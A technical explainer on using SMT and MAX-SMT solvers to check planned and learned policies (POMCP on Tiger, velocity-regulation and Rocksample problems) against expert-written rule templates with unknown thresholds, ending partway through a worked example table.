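# Checking the decisions of learned and planned policies against expert rules with SMT and MAX-SMT solvers

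## Policies, execution traces and what a solver does

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and decides whether any choice of values makes it true. Engineers mostly use SMT solvers to find bugs in software and chip designs. Some researchers use them to test whether a decision-making program, such as a robot's planner or a neural network, acts as an expert says it should. The expert writes a specification of the expected behaviour in logic, and the solver searches for decisions that conflict with it.

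A policy is the part of a program that maps what an agent knows to the action it takes. Anyone can read a thermostat's policy off its dial, but nobody can do that with a modern planner or a trained network, which is why a solver is useful here. A toy problem involving a tiger is enough to introduce most of the ideas.

### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, put an agent in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1, but it hears the tiger behind the wrong door 15% of the time. Listening doesn't move the tiger. Opening either door ends the round, and the tiger then moves to a random door.

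This is a small example of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP consists of a set of hidden states (here two, tiger left and tiger right), a set of actions (listen, open left, open right), a set of observations (a sound from the left or from the right), and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The reward function gives the expected payoff of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

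Since the agent never sees the state, it has to act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator only rescales the numbers so that they sum to 1. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a correctly computed belief summarises the whole past, so further detail about earlier actions and sounds would not help the agent earn more reward. A record of one decision therefore needs only the belief and the action.

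In Tiger the formula becomes very simple, because listening does not move anything. Write p for the probability that the reward is behind the right door. Hearing the tiger on the left favours the right door, and the update is

p′ = 0.85p / (0.85p + 0.15(1 − p))

Starting from p = 0.5, one such sound gives 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. A second gives 0.7225/0.745, about 0.970. In terms of odds, each sound in favour of a door multiplies the odds on that door by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, and each sound against it divides them by the same number. A sound for and a sound against therefore cancel exactly, and the belief depends only on the difference d between the two counts:

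p = 1 / (1 + (3/17)^d)

| Sounds for the door minus sounds against | Belief that the reward is behind it | Expected reward of opening it now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The last column is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. If the agent has one move left, opening beats listening when 110p − 100 is greater than −1, that is, when p is above 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if the agent has an unlimited future, the best policy is to keep listening until one side is two sounds ahead. An agent that follows this policy opens at 0.970, so it never reaches 0.995. When they cut hearing reliability from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead grew to five sounds.

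Even here, an expert's intuition can be wrong. With exactly two moves left, the optimal policy listens at every belief, which contradicts the reasonable-sounding rule "open a door once you are 90% sure". Opening a door would reset the tiger, and the last move would then have to be made without any information about where it is, so it is better to listen first and open a door on the final move. A solver that compared this policy with the 90% rule would report a conflict caused by an error in the rule.

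### Planned and learned policies

The Tiger policy fits in one sentence because the problem is tiny. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) note in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of moves is finite (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes) and undecidable when it is unlimited. People who work with real robots therefore use approximate solutions.

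POMCP, short for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning, is one of the best known. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, designed it to choose one action at a time, at the moment when the agent needs it. It requires a simulator: a program that takes a state and an action and returns a sampled next state, observation and reward. Before each real move, POMCP plays out a large number of simulated futures, each from a state that it draws at random from the current belief. It stores these futures in a branching tree of actions and observations. At a point in the tree where it has already tried every action, it picks the action with the highest value of

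V + c · √(log N / n)

Here V is the average total reward of earlier simulations that took this action at this point, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the point, and n is the number that took the action. The second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. Once a simulation leaves the existing tree, the planner adds one new node and chooses actions by a default rule that takes little computation, such as picking at random. When the search time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average and receives a real observation. POMCP then keeps only the branch that matches this action and observation, and starts a new search from there.

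POMCP also approximates the belief, using a collection of sampled states, or particles. A belief of 0.85 means about 85% of the particles have the reward behind that door. To update the collection, the planner draws a particle, simulates the agent's last action from it, and keeps the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until the collection is full.

Silver and Veness proved that the search converges to the optimal policy if the belief is correct, the number of moves is finite and c has a suitable value. They applied the search to a version of PacMan with about 10^56 states. The proof doesn't guarantee good decisions on a particular robot, because the number of simulations is always finite and someone has to set c by hand. If c is too small, the planner can settle on an action that happened to do well in the first few simulations and stop looking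 at the alternatives.

POMCP does not store an explicit policy. It computes an action only when the agent reaches a belief and the planner runs its search, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Reading the source code explains how the search works, but is not enough to tell whether a delivery robot will speed down a cluttered aisle.

A learned policy, by contrast, is stored in full in a file, as the weights of a neural network. The network takes a list of numbers that describe the situation and passes them through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum; a common choice replaces negative values with zero. The final layer produces a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the actions earn good rewards or match good examples. The result is a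 very long list of numbers, and no single weight in it corresponds to a statement such as "slow down when the view is poor".

### Traces

One can run any kind of policy and record what it does. A trace is a set of recorded runs. Each run is a sequence of steps, and each step is one decision, recorded as the agent's belief at that moment and the action it took. If the agent can see the true state, the step records the state instead of the belief. Here is an invented Tiger trace with two runs.

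| Run | Step | Belief in the likelier door | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | listen |
| A | 2 | 0.85 | listen |
| A | 3 | 0.970 | open the likelier door |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | open a door |

Run A follows the optimal policy. In run B the agent opens a door without listening, for an expected reward of −45. Mazzi and colleagues recorded this mistake in POMCP. When they lowered its constant c from the proper value of 110 to 65, about 2% of the decisions were wrong, and most of those were to open a door immediately.

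Real traces are longer and noisier. For Tiger, the same researchers generated traces of 1,000 runs each, with at most 10 steps per run and 2^15 (32,768) particles. The recorded beliefs differ slightly from the values that Bayes' rule gives. One trace in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) contains steps with beliefs of 0.847 and 0.860. Both presumably approximate the exact value 0.85, since the neighbouring exact values, 0.50 and 0.970, are far away. Anyone who compares a trace with a sharp threshold has to allow for this noise.

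### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable

The simplest kind of solver handles Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Its formulas contain only variables that are true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Take

(listen or open) and (not listen)

Setting listen to false and open to true makes the formula true, so the formula is satisfiable. If we add "and (not open)", no assignment makes it true, so it is unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiability is a much stronger result because it covers every possible assignment, while satisfiability requires only one that works.

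True and false are not enough for policies, whose rules contain probabilities, speeds and distances. SMT extends SAT by letting statements from some mathematical theory stand where the true-or-false variables stood. The theory that matters most here is linear real arithmetic. It allows comparisons between sums of real-valued unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number, such as 3x + 2y ≤ 7. It does not allow one unknown multiplied by another. For example, let p be a real number between 0 and 1 and let "open" be true or false:

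(if open, then p ≥ 0.9) and open

An SMT solver reports that this is satisfiable and returns values that prove it, perhaps p = 0.95 with open true. Now add a condition:

(if open, then p ≥ 0.9) and open and (p ≤ 0.85)

"Open" has to be true, so p has to be at least 0.9, which contradicts the last condition. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable". It combines a search over the true-or-false parts with a procedure for systems of inequalities, so it doesn't have to try values of p one by one. For linear real arithmetic, a solver can in principle always reach a correct answer, though it may take a long time. There is no such guarantee for some richer theories, such as those with sines and exponentials.

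### Looking for one case that breaks the rule

Suppose an expert wants to know whether a policy always obeys a rule. Trying out beliefs will not settle the matter, since there are infinitely many values of p between 0 and 1, and a million successful tests leave gaps between the tested points. But "the policy always obeys the rule" is false exactly when there is at least one input on which the policy breaks it. So one gives the solver a formula that describes such an input:

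(the policy takes this action on input x) and (the rule forbids this action on input x)

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns a counterexample, a concrete input on which the policy breaks the specification. If it is unsatisfiable, the policy meets the specification on every input.

Tiger is small enough to do this by hand. Take a policy that looks one move ahead and opens the right door whenever doing so has a higher expected reward than listening, so whenever 110p − 100 > −1. The rule is that the agent should open this door only if p is at least 0.9. The formula for a violation is

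(110p − 100 > −1) and (p < 0.9)

The first part simplifies to p > 0.9, which contradicts the second. The formula is unsatisfiable, and the policy obeys the rule at every belief, including all those that nobody has tested. Now let a more cautious expert demand p ≥ 0.95. The violation formula becomes

(110p − 100 > −1) and (p < 0.95)

and the solver might return p = 0.92, where opening has an expected reward of +1.2 and breaks the new rule.

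An agent that starts at 0.5 can only hold beliefs produced by a whole number of sounds. These jump from 0.85 to 0.970, so the agent never reaches 0.92 and the cautious expert need not worry about this counterexample. It satisfies the formula, but only because the formula allows beliefs that cannot occur. If the expert adds a constraint that limits p to the reachable values, the formula becomes unsatisfiable and the policy passes.

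The opposite mistake, adding a constraint that no belief satisfies, is worse. A constraint such as p > 1 makes every violation formula unsatisfiable, so every rule appears to hold. An unsatisfiable result shows that a rule holds only if the formula describes the policy and its inputs correctly. A simple precaution is to run the solver on the description without the violation and check that the result is satisfiable.

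### When not every constraint can hold

A plain SMT solver finds a solution only if all the constraints can hold together, which suits a search for violations but works badly for describing recorded behaviour. Suppose an expert thinks that the agent in the invented trace opens a door when its belief in that door reaches some threshold x, and wants to find x. Each step gives one constraint. The agent listened at 0.50 and at 0.85, so x > 0.50 and x > 0.85. It opened a door at 0.970, so x ≤ 0.970. In run B it opened a door at 0.50, so x ≤ 0.50. No value of x satisfies all four constraints, so a plain SMT solver returns only "unsatisfiable", as it would for almost any trace of a real policy.

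MAX-SMT deals with this by splitting the constraints into two groups. A hard constraint is one that every solution must satisfy. A soft constraint may be broken, at a cost equal to its weight. If wᵢ is the weight of soft constraint i, and vᵢ is 1 when a solution breaks that constraint and 0 when it does not, the problem is to

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ, subject to every hard constraint.

A MAX-SMT problem has no solution only if the hard constraints contradict one another.

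If the four constraints from the trace are soft, with a weight of 1 each, any threshold x above 0.85 and up to 0.970 breaks only the constraint from run B. Every other choice breaks two, so the solver picks a threshold in that range, and the broken constraint identifies the decision to open a door blind. The result depends on the weights. If the constraint from run B had a weight of 3, the solver would instead choose a threshold of 0.50 or lower, which breaks constraints with a total weight of 2, and the rule would describe an agent that opens doors at even odds. A hard constraint such as x ≥ 0.9 would rule that out whatever the weights. Mazzi and colleagues give every soft constraint equal weight, so their solver satisfies as many as it can.

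### Recorded decisions and possible decisions

One can ask whether the decisions a policy has already made obey the expert's rule, or whether it could ever make a decision that breaks the rule. The formulas for these two questions differ in what is known and what the solver has to find.

For recorded decisions, the beliefs and actions are fixed numbers from the trace. MAX-SMT finds values for the thresholds that the expert left open in the rule, so that the rule agrees with as many steps as possible. This requires no knowledge of how the policy works internally. XPOMCP, which Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli developed for POMCP, takes this approach. An expert who suspects that a robot sometimes drives fast through probable clutter gets a list of the recorded moments when it did. An empty list means only that the robot did not do so during those runs.

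To check the decisions a policy could make, the rule is fixed and the input is unknown, so the formula has to contain the policy itself. A neural network can be encoded this way because its weighted sums and simple non-linear functions translate into constraints. Mazzi and colleagues cite several methods that either confirm a property of a network or return a counterexample. POMCP has no comparable functions to translate. It chooses each action by running new random simulations, so the same belief can lead to different actions on different runs. In 2021, Mazzi and colleagues knew of no equivalent method for verifying a property of a POMCP policy. Their later paper mentions work that applies statistical model checking to POMCP, using many sampled runs to judge whether a property holds. They note that this method gives its answer at a chosen level of confidence, checks properties of states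 whereas XPOMCP's rules concern beliefs, and needs a large number of particles.

How much a trace leaves unexplored depends on the problem. In Tiger, a few hundred runs visit practically every belief the agent can hold, apart from particle noise, so a trace leaves little unexplored except the planner's own randomness. In the robot problem that Mazzi and colleagues use as their running example, the path has eight segments, each clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. A belief is a distribution over 3^8, or 6,561, combinations, but a trace of 100 runs records only 3,500 decisions.

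## Writing an expert's expectation as a rule with unknown thresholds

An expert who expects a delivery robot to "move fast only when you are confident that the path is clear" can write that down without knowing how the robot's planner works. A solver can't use the sentence until someone decides which speeds count as fast, which part of the path has to be clear, how much confidence is enough, and whether the robot may still drive slowly on a clear path. For XPOMCP, Mazzi and colleagues designed a small language in which the expert specifies all of these except the level of confidence, which is left as an unknown threshold that the solver computes from a trace. The rule with its threshold still unknown is called a rule template.

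### The velocity-regulation problem

In the running example of Mazzi and colleagues, a robot follows a path of eight segments, each divided into subsegments of different lengths. All subsegments in a segment have the same difficulty, which is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot knows where it is and how much time has passed, but it can't see the difficulty. In each subsegment it chooses a slow, medium or fast speed. Its reward is the length of the subsegment multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 respectively, minus 100 if it collides.

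Mazzi (2022), in *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning*, gives the probability of a collision at each speed, along with the probability that the robot's sensor reports obstacles:

| Segment | Collision, slow | Collision, medium | Collision, fast | Sensor reports obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.44 |
| Lightly obstructed | 0 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
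| Heavily obstructed | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The sensor gives one noisy reading per subsegment. It reports obstacles 44% of the time when the segment is clear, and it hardly distinguishes light from heavy obstruction. Suppose the robot enters a segment with equal belief in each of the three difficulties. By Bayes' rule, its belief that the segment is clear rises to 0.62 after one reading of "no obstacles", 0.83 after two and 0.94 after three. A robot that waits until it is 90% sure therefore needs three such readings in a row, and by then it has driven through a fair part of the segment.

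On the printed numbers, the robot should never drive fast, yet POMCP did so in the experiments. The longest subsegment is 1.4 metres. If the robot is certain that this subsegment is clear, driving fast earns 4.2 minus an expected collision penalty of 2.8, which leaves 1.4. Medium speed earns 2.8 with no risk. The robot's speed changes neither the difficulty of the path nor what the sensor reports, so driving fast brings no later benefit to make up the difference. Either the simulator used slightly different numbers or the fast moves reduced the robot's reward. A fitted rule can't show which, because it describes when the robot drives fast, not whether it should.

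### Turning the sentence into a formula

The expert first chooses the action, here fast. "The path" is harder to define. Mazzi and colleagues limited it to the current segment to keep the rule short. They accepted some inaccuracy, because they expected the confidence the robot requires to vary a little with segment length, elapsed time and the difficulty of the other segments.

The robot's belief covers all 6,561 combinations of difficulties, whereas the rule needs only the probability that one segment is clear. A function called diff does the conversion. It takes a belief, a segment and a difficulty, and adds up the probabilities of every combination in which that segment has that difficulty. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the resulting probabilities that the current segment is clear, lightly obstructed and heavily obstructed. "Confident that the path is clear" becomes p₀ ≥ x₁, where x₁ is the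 unknown threshold, and the whole sentence becomes

fast ⇒ p₀ ≥ x₁

In *Rule-based Shield Synthesis for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli give an example of a rule the expert gets back, which is that the robot moves fast if it is at least 93.4% confident.

The language's syntax is based on SMT-LIB, a standard input format for SMT solvers, but uses a + b instead of (+ a b). A template starts with a header that lists the contents of the trace.

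| Header entry | What it declares | In velocity regulation |
|---|---|---|
| actions | the actions available to the agent | slow, medium, fast |
| belief | how the trace stores a hidden state | an integer code for each combination of difficulties |
| problemInfo | facts that hold in every run | the number of segments, and of subsegments in each |
| runInfo | facts about a single run | nothing |
| stepInfo | facts about a single step | current segment and subsegment |

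The unknown thresholds come after the header, each with a type. The type "prob" restricts a threshold to values between 0 and 1. The expert can then define functions such as diff. A simpler function, p, turns the particle counts that POMCP stores into probabilities. The rules come next, one for each action the expert cares about. A rule can also group several actions that the expert regards as equivalent. An optional "where" clause at the end contains the hard constraints.

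For the fast action, the template is

fast ⇔ (p₀ ≥ x₁ or p₂ ≤ x₂), where x₁ ≥ 0.9

The expert uses the "where" clause to state that anything below 90% does not count as confidence. The clause can also cap the risk of a collision. In Tiger, the template has a listening threshold and an opening threshold for each door. The "where" clause makes the thresholds equal for the two doors, since nothing distinguishes left from right, and this reduces the unknowns from four to two.

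The second condition, p₂ ≤ x₂, was not in the English sentence. It requires the robot to drive fast if heavy obstruction is sufficiently unlikely. With x₂ = 0.01, a robot whose belief is p₀ = 0.6, p₁ = 0.395 and p₂ = 0.005 would have to drive fast, although the segment has only a 60% chance of being clear. Such a belief is unlikely to arise, because the readings that count against heavy obstruction also count against light obstruction. Still, the requirement would surprise an expert who had read only the English sentence.

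### Only when, whenever and exactly when

An earlier version of the language joined the action to its condition with the single word "when", which is ambiguous in English. The later version has three connectives. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the robot drives at medium speed through a segment that it believes is clear with probability 0.95. Whether the expert can object depends on the connective:

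| Rule | In words | Medium speed at p₀ = 0.95 | Fast at p₀ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast ⇒ p₀ ≥ 0.9 | fast only when confident | allowed | violation |
| fast ⇐ p₀ ≥ 0.9 | fast whenever confident | violation | allowed |
| fast ⇔ p₀ ≥ 0.9 | fast exactly when confident | violation | violation |

An expert who worries about collisions wants the robot to drive fast *only when* the rule's condition holds, and has no objection to a slow robot. Even a robot that never drives fast satisfies this rule. A warehouse manager who worries about late deliveries wants the robot to drive fast *whenever* the condition holds, which is also true of a robot that always drives fast.

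The choice between "only when", "whenever" and "exactly when" matters even more while the threshold is unknown. In an invented trace, the robot drove fast at p₀ = 0.95, 0.93 and 0.40, and at medium speed at 0.85 and 0.60. The fast step at 0.40 looks reckless, and the expert would like to find it. The solver looks for a threshold that breaks as few steps as possible. Under "only when", any threshold up to 0.40 breaks none, so the solver can choose one that allows the reckless step. Under "whenever", any threshold above 0.85 breaks none, so the reckless step again goes unreported. Under "exactly when", a threshold of 0.40 would break the two medium-speed steps, so the solver instead picks one between 0.85 and 0.93, which breaks only the reckless step.

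This is a good reason to prefer "exactly when", which all the templates in Mazzi and colleagues' experiments use. However, the list of violations then includes harmlessly cautious decisions. An expert who wants only the safety half of the rule can keep "only when" and use the "where" clause to force the threshold up to 0.9.

### Revising a template

Experts rarely get the template right the first time. Mazzi works through an example with 370 recorded steps, on a version of the map in which one subsegment of the last segment is much shorter than the rest. The initial template is the one for fast driving above, but with a lower limit of 0.8 on x₁. The solver returns

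fast ⇔ (p₀ ≥ 0.858 or p₂ ≤ 0.004)

and six steps break it. Three of the six are in the short subsegment, where the robot drove slowly even though it was up to 95.5% sure that the segment was clear. The collision table explains why. At one of these steps the belief was (0.895, 0.102, 0.003), so medium speed would have carried an expected collision cost of about 0.61. What it gains over slow speed is the length of the subsegment, which is tiny here. The robot was behaving sensibly, and the template was wrong to ignore length. In the other three steps the robot drove fast with p₀ between 0.789 and 0.828, a little below the threshold.

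Mazzi then excludes the short subsegment and adds a third alternative, that p₀ and p₁ both exceed thresholds of their own. The new rule is

fast ⇔ (p₀ ≥ 0.841 or p₂ ≤ 0.004 or (p₀ ≥ 0.789 and p₁ ≥ 0.156))

and only two steps break it. Fewer violations don't necessarily make a better test, though. The new threshold of 0.789 is exactly the lowest p₀ at which the robot had driven fast, so the extra alternative has simply absorbed the moves that the earlier rule flagged. One of the two remaining violations is a slow move at (0.826, 0.162, 0.013), while one of the absorbed steps is a fast move at (0.828, 0.162, 0.010). The beliefs are nearly identical and the speeds are at opposite ends of the scale. No sensible threshold on the current belief will separate them, so either the decision depended on something outside the template or the planner's random simulations tipped it. An expert who keeps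 adding alternatives until the list of violations is empty ends up with a description of the policy and no longer has an expectation to compare it with.

A further revision adds a rule for slow driving:

slow ⇔ (p₁ ≥ 0.244 or p₂ ≥ 0.024)

Now 38 steps break the rules, and 35 of these are medium-speed moves where the rule requires slow speed. In three of those 35, the belief was close to one third for each difficulty, so the robot could not tell which was ahead. With that belief, medium speed has a 6.5% chance of a collision, which means an expected penalty of 6.5 against a gain of at most 1.4. Mazzi suggests that a designer who finds this risk unacceptable could, for instance, give POMCP more particles.

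Extra alternatives also require more data. The third alternative covers beliefs that seldom occur. In later tests with a template of this form, Mazzi needed 35 ordinary runs before the fitted rule performed best as a filter on the robot's actions. Ten runs were enough when a program steered POMCP towards the beliefs that would determine the thresholds.

### Rules about earlier and later steps

The rules so far have each covered a single step, but Rocksample, a standard test problem, requires some memory. A robot moves around an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks in known positions, some valuable and some worthless. It gains 10 for sampling a valuable rock, loses 100 for sampling a worthless one, and gains 10 for leaving by the eastern edge. The robot can check a rock from a distance with a sensor that is correct with probability ½(1 + 2^(−d/α)), where d is the distance to the rock and α is the quality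 of the sensor. The sensor is always correct at distance zero and little better than chance far away.

The expert expects the robot to sample a rock exactly when it is standing on the rock, has not already taken it, and believes with at least probability u that it is valuable, where u ≥ 0.8. Mazzi and colleagues express the second condition with a function called collected, which takes a rock and a step number and is true if the robot sampled at that rock's position at an earlier step in the same run. Without this function, a robot that had just taken a good rock and still rated it as valuable would break the rule by driving off, because the rule would require it to sample the same rock again.

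Including history this way adds very little work for the solver. The trace already contains the earlier steps, so the value of collected for each rock and step is known to be true or false before the search for u begins, and the search requires no reasoning about time.

Statements about the future are more awkward, but an expert can sometimes do the forecasting by hand. In the battery problem, a robot with a 10-unit battery follows a path with recharge stations 3 to 6 segments apart. Each segment uses a unit of charge with probability 0.8. The expert wants the robot to recharge when its chance of reaching the next station is too low. For a station three segments away, a robot with three or more units always makes it. One with two units fails only if both of the first two segments use a unit, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. One with a single unit needs both of those segments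 to use nothing, which has probability 0.2², or 0.04. If bᵢ is the believed probability that the battery has i units left, the chance of success is

0.04 · b₁ + 0.36 · b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + … + b₁₀

and the template is that the robot recharges exactly when it is at a station and this number is below u. A prediction about the next three moves has become a weighted sum over the current belief. The expert has to work out a separate sum for each distance.

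This works because the forecast has a simple formula. The requirement "The robot should arrive before a deadline, so it should move fast when it can" has no such formula because it depends on beliefs that the robot does not hold yet. The natural tool for such requirements is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Mazzi would like to extend the method to temporal logic but finds it unclear how to make temporal requirements soft. XPOMCP tolerates a faulty trace because each step contributes its own constraint, which the solver can give up for a small penalty. Whether a robot meets a deadline depends on the whole run, so there is no obvious single step whose constraint the solver could give up. With a finished trace, a rule could look up whether the robot arrived in time, as `collected` looks up the past, but that rule would be useless for controlling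 a robot that is still on its way.

### Experts who write the wrong rule

The approach requires an expert who knows roughly what the rule should look like. Mazzi and colleagues concede that templates can be complex, or unknown even to experts. They also concede that the approach is prone to bias and can't be applied where nobody knows the structure of the problem in advance.

Part of their answer is that a badly wrong template is easy to recognize from the violations it produces. Suppose the expert gets the rule backwards and writes that the robot should drive fast only when it is confident that the segment is heavily obstructed. The solver still finds the best thresholds it can, but it reports a long list of violations, with something like a robot that drove fast while 99% sure that the way was clear at the top. A reader can see from this that the template is wrong. If the template is right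 and the planner is faulty, the list might instead contain a robot that drove fast while 85% sure that the segment was cluttered. In both cases the solver reports only that the template and the planner disagree, and a person has to judge which is wrong.

The answer is convincing for blunders but weak for subtler errors. A template that is too permissive produces few violations or none, so nothing alerts the expert. The same happens if the expert shares the planner's mistake. Mazzi also acknowledges a gap in the evidence. The experiments used sound rules to check planners with deliberately introduced faults, so every anomaly was a bug. A good planner might surprise the expert with a better strategy than expected, and Mazzi was still looking for a suitable way to test that case.

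Another approach is to learn the rules from the traces. *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023) does this with inductive logic programming, which searches a large set of candidate rules for a short combination that explains as many examples as possible. Each example records what the robot believed, which action it took and which comparable actions it did not take. If the robot believes rock 1 has a 50% chance of being valuable and rock 2 has a 70% chance, and it samples rock 2, a good rule should recommend rock 2 in that situation and not rock 1.

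They ran POMCP in 1,000 random scenarios per problem and kept only the runs with at least average reward. The effort was considerable, as these figures for the slowest rule in each problem show:

| Problem | Examples | Candidate rules | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | about 29,600 | about 4,700 | about 45 seconds |
| Rocksample, 12 × 12 grid with 4 rocks | about 8,500 | about 29,500 | about 420 seconds |

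For rocksample, the learned rules covered more than 73% of the examples and stopped changing once the program had about 80% of the data. Under the learned rule for sampling, the robot should be on the rock, not have sampled it before, have it as its current target, and believe with at least 90% probability that it is valuable. Apart from the target condition, this rule has the same structure as the experts' handwritten template, which is decent evidence that traces can reveal the right structure.

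Other learned rules are stranger. A rock becomes a target if it is at most one cell away, or if its probability of being valuable falls in the bands that start at 70% and 80%. Under this rule, a distant rock that the robot rates at 95% is not a target. In the battery problem, the program learned that the robot should advance if the next station is at most four steps away. That condition held in every training scenario, so it doesn't help distinguish when the robot should advance. No expert would write either rule, so someone still has to read the rules the program produces.

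The team used the rules to guide POMCP's search by starting it with favourable estimates for the recommended actions. This helped most on problems larger than those in training. On a 24 × 24 grid, POMCP earned almost double the reward with the rules as without them. On a battery path of 75 steps, compared with 35 in training, it earned up to 20% more. With rules from poorer runs, the average reward fell by less than 14% on grids smaller than 18 × 18 and rose by roughly 50% on the 24 × 24 grid.

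Rules learned from a policy's own successful runs can provide good hints without being a good test of the policy. They can expose decisions that are unusual for that policy, but they will miss any mistake it makes consistently, because they include no independent standard for what the robot should do. Learning the rules also still requires expert input. People had to choose the features from which the program built its rules, including the distance to a rock and whether the robot had already sampled it, and the team left the effect of badly chosen features to future work. The program also rounded probabilities to steps of ten percentage points, while the template method returns thresholds such as 0.858. In their work on templates, Mazzi and colleagues say that the learning approach needs much more data and is hard to combine with safety requirements, and they still consider templates written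 by people important.

The more recent *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that tightens correct but overly vague specifications. These specifications are used to train policies by reward and are written in SpectRL, a language that can express temporal requirements, which XPOMCP templates cannot. An expert can require the agent to reach some region, to stay within safe states on the way, to finish one task before another, or to complete either of two tasks. AutoSpec turns the specification into a graph in which each edge is the small task of getting from one region to another without leaving the safe states. It judges whole runs and estimates how often the policy succeeds at each edge, which avoids the problem of softening temporal requirements.

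When the success rate on an edge falls below the user's threshold, AutoSpec samples runs and tries four repairs in order: trimming the target and safe regions to exclude places where runs failed, adding a waypoint, trimming the starting region, and looking for another route through the graph. It keeps the first repair that raises the success rate above the threshold. In one example with nine rooms, the middle region contained a trap the agent could not escape. AutoSpec cut out the trap, and the agent then learned a policy that satisfied the specification more often.

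Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all four repairs are sound, meaning that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. The repairs therefore preserve the expert's requirements, including any mistaken ones. If the original specification wrongly forbids a good way of doing the task, every refinement forbids it too.

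## Fitting the rule to recorded decisions with MAX-SMT

Given the expert's template and a recorded trace, the solver fills in the thresholds. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli made a first attempt at this with MAX-SMT in *Policy Interpretation for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*. In XPOMCP, the RuleSynthesis algorithm fills in the thresholds.

### One clause for each rule and step

RuleSynthesis builds a long list of clauses, which are conditions the solver has to satisfy, and then runs two optimisations. In outline:

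1. Require every threshold that stands for a probability to lie between 0 and 1, and add the expert's "where" conditions. These are the hard constraints.
2. For each action rule in the template and each step in the trace, turn the particle counts into probabilities and substitute them into the rule's condition. Only the thresholds are now unknown.
3. If the agent took a different action at that step, negate the condition.
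4. Create a new true-or-false variable, called a dummy literal, and add the clause "dummy or condition".
5. When all the clauses are in place, find thresholds that leave as few dummies true as possible.
6. Among the thresholds that reach this minimum, choose the ones nearest to the beliefs in the trace.

The template for fast driving shows what a clause looks like. Its condition is p₀ ≥ x₁ or p₂ ≤ x₂, with x₁ at least 0.9. Mazzi and colleagues give an example of a step where the robot drove fast with p₀ = 0.38 and p₂ = 0.31. The clause for it is

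dummy₁ or (0.38 ≥ x₁ or 0.31 ≤ x₂)

Since x₁ is at least 0.9, the first comparison is false. The solver can satisfy the clause by raising x₂ to 0.31 or more, or by making dummy₁ true. Now add an invented step where the robot drove at medium speed with p₀ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.10. The rule is about driving fast, so the algorithm negates the condition:

dummy₂ or not (0.70 ≥ x₁ or 0.10 ≤ x₂)

Negating an "or" requires both parts to be false, so without the dummy this clause requires x₁ > 0.70 and x₂ < 0.10. But x₂ can't be both below 0.10 and at least 0.31, so at least one of the two dummies has to be true. In the example, the fitted rule is p₀ ≥ 0.945 or p₂ ≤ 0.07. It satisfies the medium-speed clause, and XPOMCP reports the fast step as a violation.

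The 2021 paper prints the inequalities in its example clauses backwards, as p₀ ≤ x₁ or p₂ ≥ x₂. A solver given those clauses would search for a rule under which the robot speeds up when the path is obstructed. The paper's template and fitted rule have the correct inequalities.

The algorithm uses dummy literals to make constraints soft. Every clause is formally hard, but the solver can always satisfy one by making its dummy true. Each true dummy adds 1 to the penalty the solver minimizes, so the solver never uses one where the thresholds already satisfy the condition. The next section covers clauses with different penalties.

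The negation in the third line makes the rule an "exactly when" rule. Steps with the rule's action have to satisfy the condition, and all other steps have to violate it. The published algorithm always adds both kinds of clause. To fit an "only when" rule, one would keep only the clauses for steps where the agent took the action. A "whenever" rule would need only the negated clauses.

### A trace small enough to fit by hand

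Take the rule "open exactly when p ≥ x", where p is the belief in the likelier door, and an invented Tiger trace with eight steps:

| Belief p | Recorded actions | What each action requires of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | listen, listen, open | x > 0.50, x > 0.50, x ≤ 0.50 |
| 0.85 | listen, listen, open | x > 0.85, x > 0.85, x ≤ 0.85 |
| 0.97 | open, open | x ≤ 0.97, x ≤ 0.97 |

Although x can take infinitely many values, the number of broken clauses changes only at the three recorded beliefs, so there are just four cases to compare:

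| Threshold | Broken clauses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.50 | both listens at 0.50, both listens at 0.85 | 4 |
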